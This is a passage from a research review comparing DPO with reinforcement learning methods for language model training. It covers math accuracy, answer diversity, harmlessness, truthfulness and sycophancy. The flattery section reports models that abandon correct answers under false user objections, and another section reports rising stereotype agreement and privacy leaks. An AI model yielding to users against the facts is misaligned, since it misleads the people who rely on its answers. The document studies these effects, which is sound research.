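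Xiong and colleagues attribute much of GRPO's lead over a basic reinforcement learning algorithm to the way it handles problems for which every sampled solution is wrong. These solutions all get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and GRPO learns nothing from the problem. The basic algorithm makes all of them less likely, which hurt performance. This probably doesn't explain GRPO's lead over DPO, because DPO can't learn from these problems either, since it needs a right solution to pair with a wrong one.

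### How far the model has to move

These results seem to conflict with those of Lanchantin and colleagues, who found that online DPO did as well as GRPO in mathematics. One difference is how much the models improved. Lanchantin and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions, and both methods raised its accuracy on Math500 by about 11 points. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, accuracy on the same test rose by 35 to 40 points.

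Tajwar and colleagues found that sampling new answers during training helps most when the starting model rarely writes good ones. Iterative DPO samples new answers only in rounds, so it may find and reinforce rare solutions more slowly than PPO or GRPO. Online-DPO-R1 benefited from fine-tuning before DPO, which fits this explanation because fine-tuning makes good solutions more common. But the studies also used different models and training code, so the starting model's distance from good answers is only a plausible explanation.

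Some research from 2026 assumes that reinforcement learning is better. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) chose GRPO over DPO because exploring new solutions is "crucial" in mathematics, but gives this as a reason rather than a finding. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) compares PPO, RLOO, GRPO and several variants, but not DPO. The algorithms it tests differ only in how they calculate advantages. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, PPO averaged 34.0% over eight mathematics tests and GRPO 34.2%, so GRPO's lead over PPO in 2025 may not hold for other models.

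Like Xu and colleagues' programming results, a lead in mathematics with exact rewards says little about RLHF with a learned reward model.

### How many different good answers a model gives

Variety matters when someone asks for ten story ideas. In theory, DPO and RLHF should give equally varied answers, because they have the same ideal policy at the same $\beta$. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give two answers, and people score one of them 0.1 higher. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the ideal policy gives the better answer about 2.7 times as often as the other. At 0.01, it gives the better answer about 22,000 times as often. Variety therefore depends heavily on the penalty strength $\beta$, and real training may not reach the ideal policy.

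Early evidence suggested that RLHF reduces variety. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to summarise text and found that PPO made the summaries less varied than supervised fine-tuning did, both in wording and according to a neural network that measured similarity. But a model can produce varied answers by writing nonsense, so *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how many different good answers a model gives.

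They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified only the input format, and had each model write 32 programs per task. A program counted as good if it ran on all the test inputs without an error and returned a result. Two programs counted as different if they returned different results for at least one input. The team also used 100 creative writing prompts, for which GPT-4.1-mini judged the quality of the stories and the similarity of their ideas.

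Preference-trained models wrote good programs that were more alike, but they wrote many more of them. For example, if one model writes 12 good programs out of 32, all different, and another writes 28, eight of them duplicates, the second still has 20 distinct good programs to the first's 12. Preference-trained models gave more distinct good answers than supervised ones in both programming and creative writing.

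The next table compares DPO models with models trained by reinforcement learning. The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation, and a positive number means reinforcement learning scored higher.

| Quality measured | Programs, effect size | Programs, p-value | Stories, effect size | Stories, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of answers | +0.10 | 1.0 | +0.51 | 0.055 |
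| Distinct good answers | −0.14 | 0.30 | +0.59 | 0.025 |
| Variety of wording | −0.78 | 0.004 | +0.28 | 0.82 |
| Variety regardless of quality | −0.01 | 1.0 | −0.40 | 0.02 |

In programming, the two groups gave about as many distinct good answers, though the reinforcement learning models used less varied wording and program structure. In creative writing, the reinforcement learning models' stories were more alike, but their quality was high enough that these models still gave more distinct good answers. So the ranking can depend on whether a researcher counts all differences between answers or only those between good ones.

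However, nearly all of these comparisons probably measure what reinforcement learning adds after DPO, rather than how DPO and RLHF compare as alternatives. The reinforcement learning versions of Tülu 3 had already been through DPO, and Shypula and colleagues avoided pairing Tülu models with Meta's own chat models. The training after DPO also mostly used tasks whose answers could be checked.

The direct comparison found no advantage for reinforcement learning over DPO, even though reinforcement learning increased the number of distinct good programs by 2.5 standard deviations relative to supervised models and DPO by only 0.4. The gap between those two figures is misleading because the DPO average includes the older Tülu 2 models, which have no matching versions trained by reinforcement learning.

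### Harmlessness and truthfulness

Training on preference data can improve a quality only if the labels reward that quality, directly or by accident. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested this in *More RLHF, More Trust?* with three Pythia models and Llama 7B. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers from about 100,000 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then trained it separately with PPO and DPO. The reward model for PPO was trained on the same pairs.

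| Quality | Test | Result after PPO and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The most toxic of five continuations of each sentence | Almost no net change with either method |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | Rose from under 40% to over 80% with both |
| Recognising wrongdoing | Share of 983 immoral acts that the model failed to call wrong | Fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO |
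| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions | Accuracy fell by 25%, averaged over both methods |
| Privacy | 1,800 attempts to extract information that the user had asked the model to protect | Leaks rose by 12%, averaged over both methods |

PPO and DPO changed the models in much the same way. Even the two-point difference in recognising wrongdoing is small compared with the improvement from either method. Supervised fine-tuning, which came before PPO or DPO, caused most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes and most of the fall in truthfulness. But the increase in privacy leaks came mainly from PPO and DPO.

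The labels help explain the small change in toxicity. An automated detector rated 5.7% of the chosen answers as highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones, so the pairs favoured less toxic answers only slightly. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers also trained the models on the toxic ones among them.

These models were small and are now old, and the team used recommended settings instead of searching for the best ones for each method. Results from other experiments were less even. PPO's large lead in safety in Xu and colleagues' study and DPO's lead in truthfulness in Ivison and colleagues' study both depended on the training data.

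Harmlessness made up half of the GRPO reward in the more recent comparison by Wiliński and colleagues. With Qwen, the ranking was the same for adult and child audiences but changed with the starting model. DPO led GRPO by 7 points for adults and 9 for children when training started from the fine-tuned model, but trailed by 29 and 22 points when it started from the Instruct model. These win rates combine harmlessness with helpfulness, so they can't show which method made the answers safer.

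### Flattery

A model can learn to please users even when its training data contains no flattery. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. They chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 objections, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake".

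The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave in to false objections 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO. Only 4% of the DPO examples had more than one turn. A search found 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact, and the chosen answer didn't give in to a false objection in any of them.

The team traced most of the increase to Olmo 3's delta learning pairs, whose chosen answers came from a large Qwen model and rejected answers from a small one. The larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO trains a model to favour the chosen answers over the rejected ones, and in doing so it apparently passes on some of the larger model's tendency to agree. The rate rose to 35% when the team trained on these pairs alone and fell to 0.6% when they swapped the chosen and rejected labels.

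Across 15 DPO models trained on answers from different pairs of models, the log ratio of the paired models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the results. Six related methods, including IPO and SimPO, raised the rate at least as much as DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone raised it less than half as much as DPO. The comparison between the two answers therefore seems to matter more than the content of the chosen one.

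But DPO does not always have this effect. Tülu 3's official DPO stage slightly reduced the rate, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores close to zero, between −0.018 and +0.024, for seven of the datasets used in that stage. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's answers with Qwen pairs, DPO more than doubled the rate. Those pairs also looked neutral, so DPO can change how much a model flatters even when the dataset's visible content scores low for sycophancy.

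Reinforcement learning can also make a model more or less flattering, depending on the reward. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes 40 GRPO runs that each emphasised or suppressed one value, such as mentorship. On a scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), a neutral run scored 2.61. Nineteen of the 20 runs that emphasised a value scored higher, and all 20 that suppressed one scored lower. The confidence intervals of 38 runs overlapped the neutral run's, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single value.

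These experiments used different data and measures of flattery, so they can't show whether DPO or RLHF leads to more of it. Olmo 3's flattery rate stayed about the same during the reinforcement learning that followed DPO, but that stage rewarded correct solutions and did not use the preference pairs. A fair test would train a reward model on the same Qwen pairs and run PPO or GRPO against it. The reward model might pick up the larger model's tendency to agree, as the DPO-trained model did, or it might learn only that the larger model's answers are better written and more accurate.
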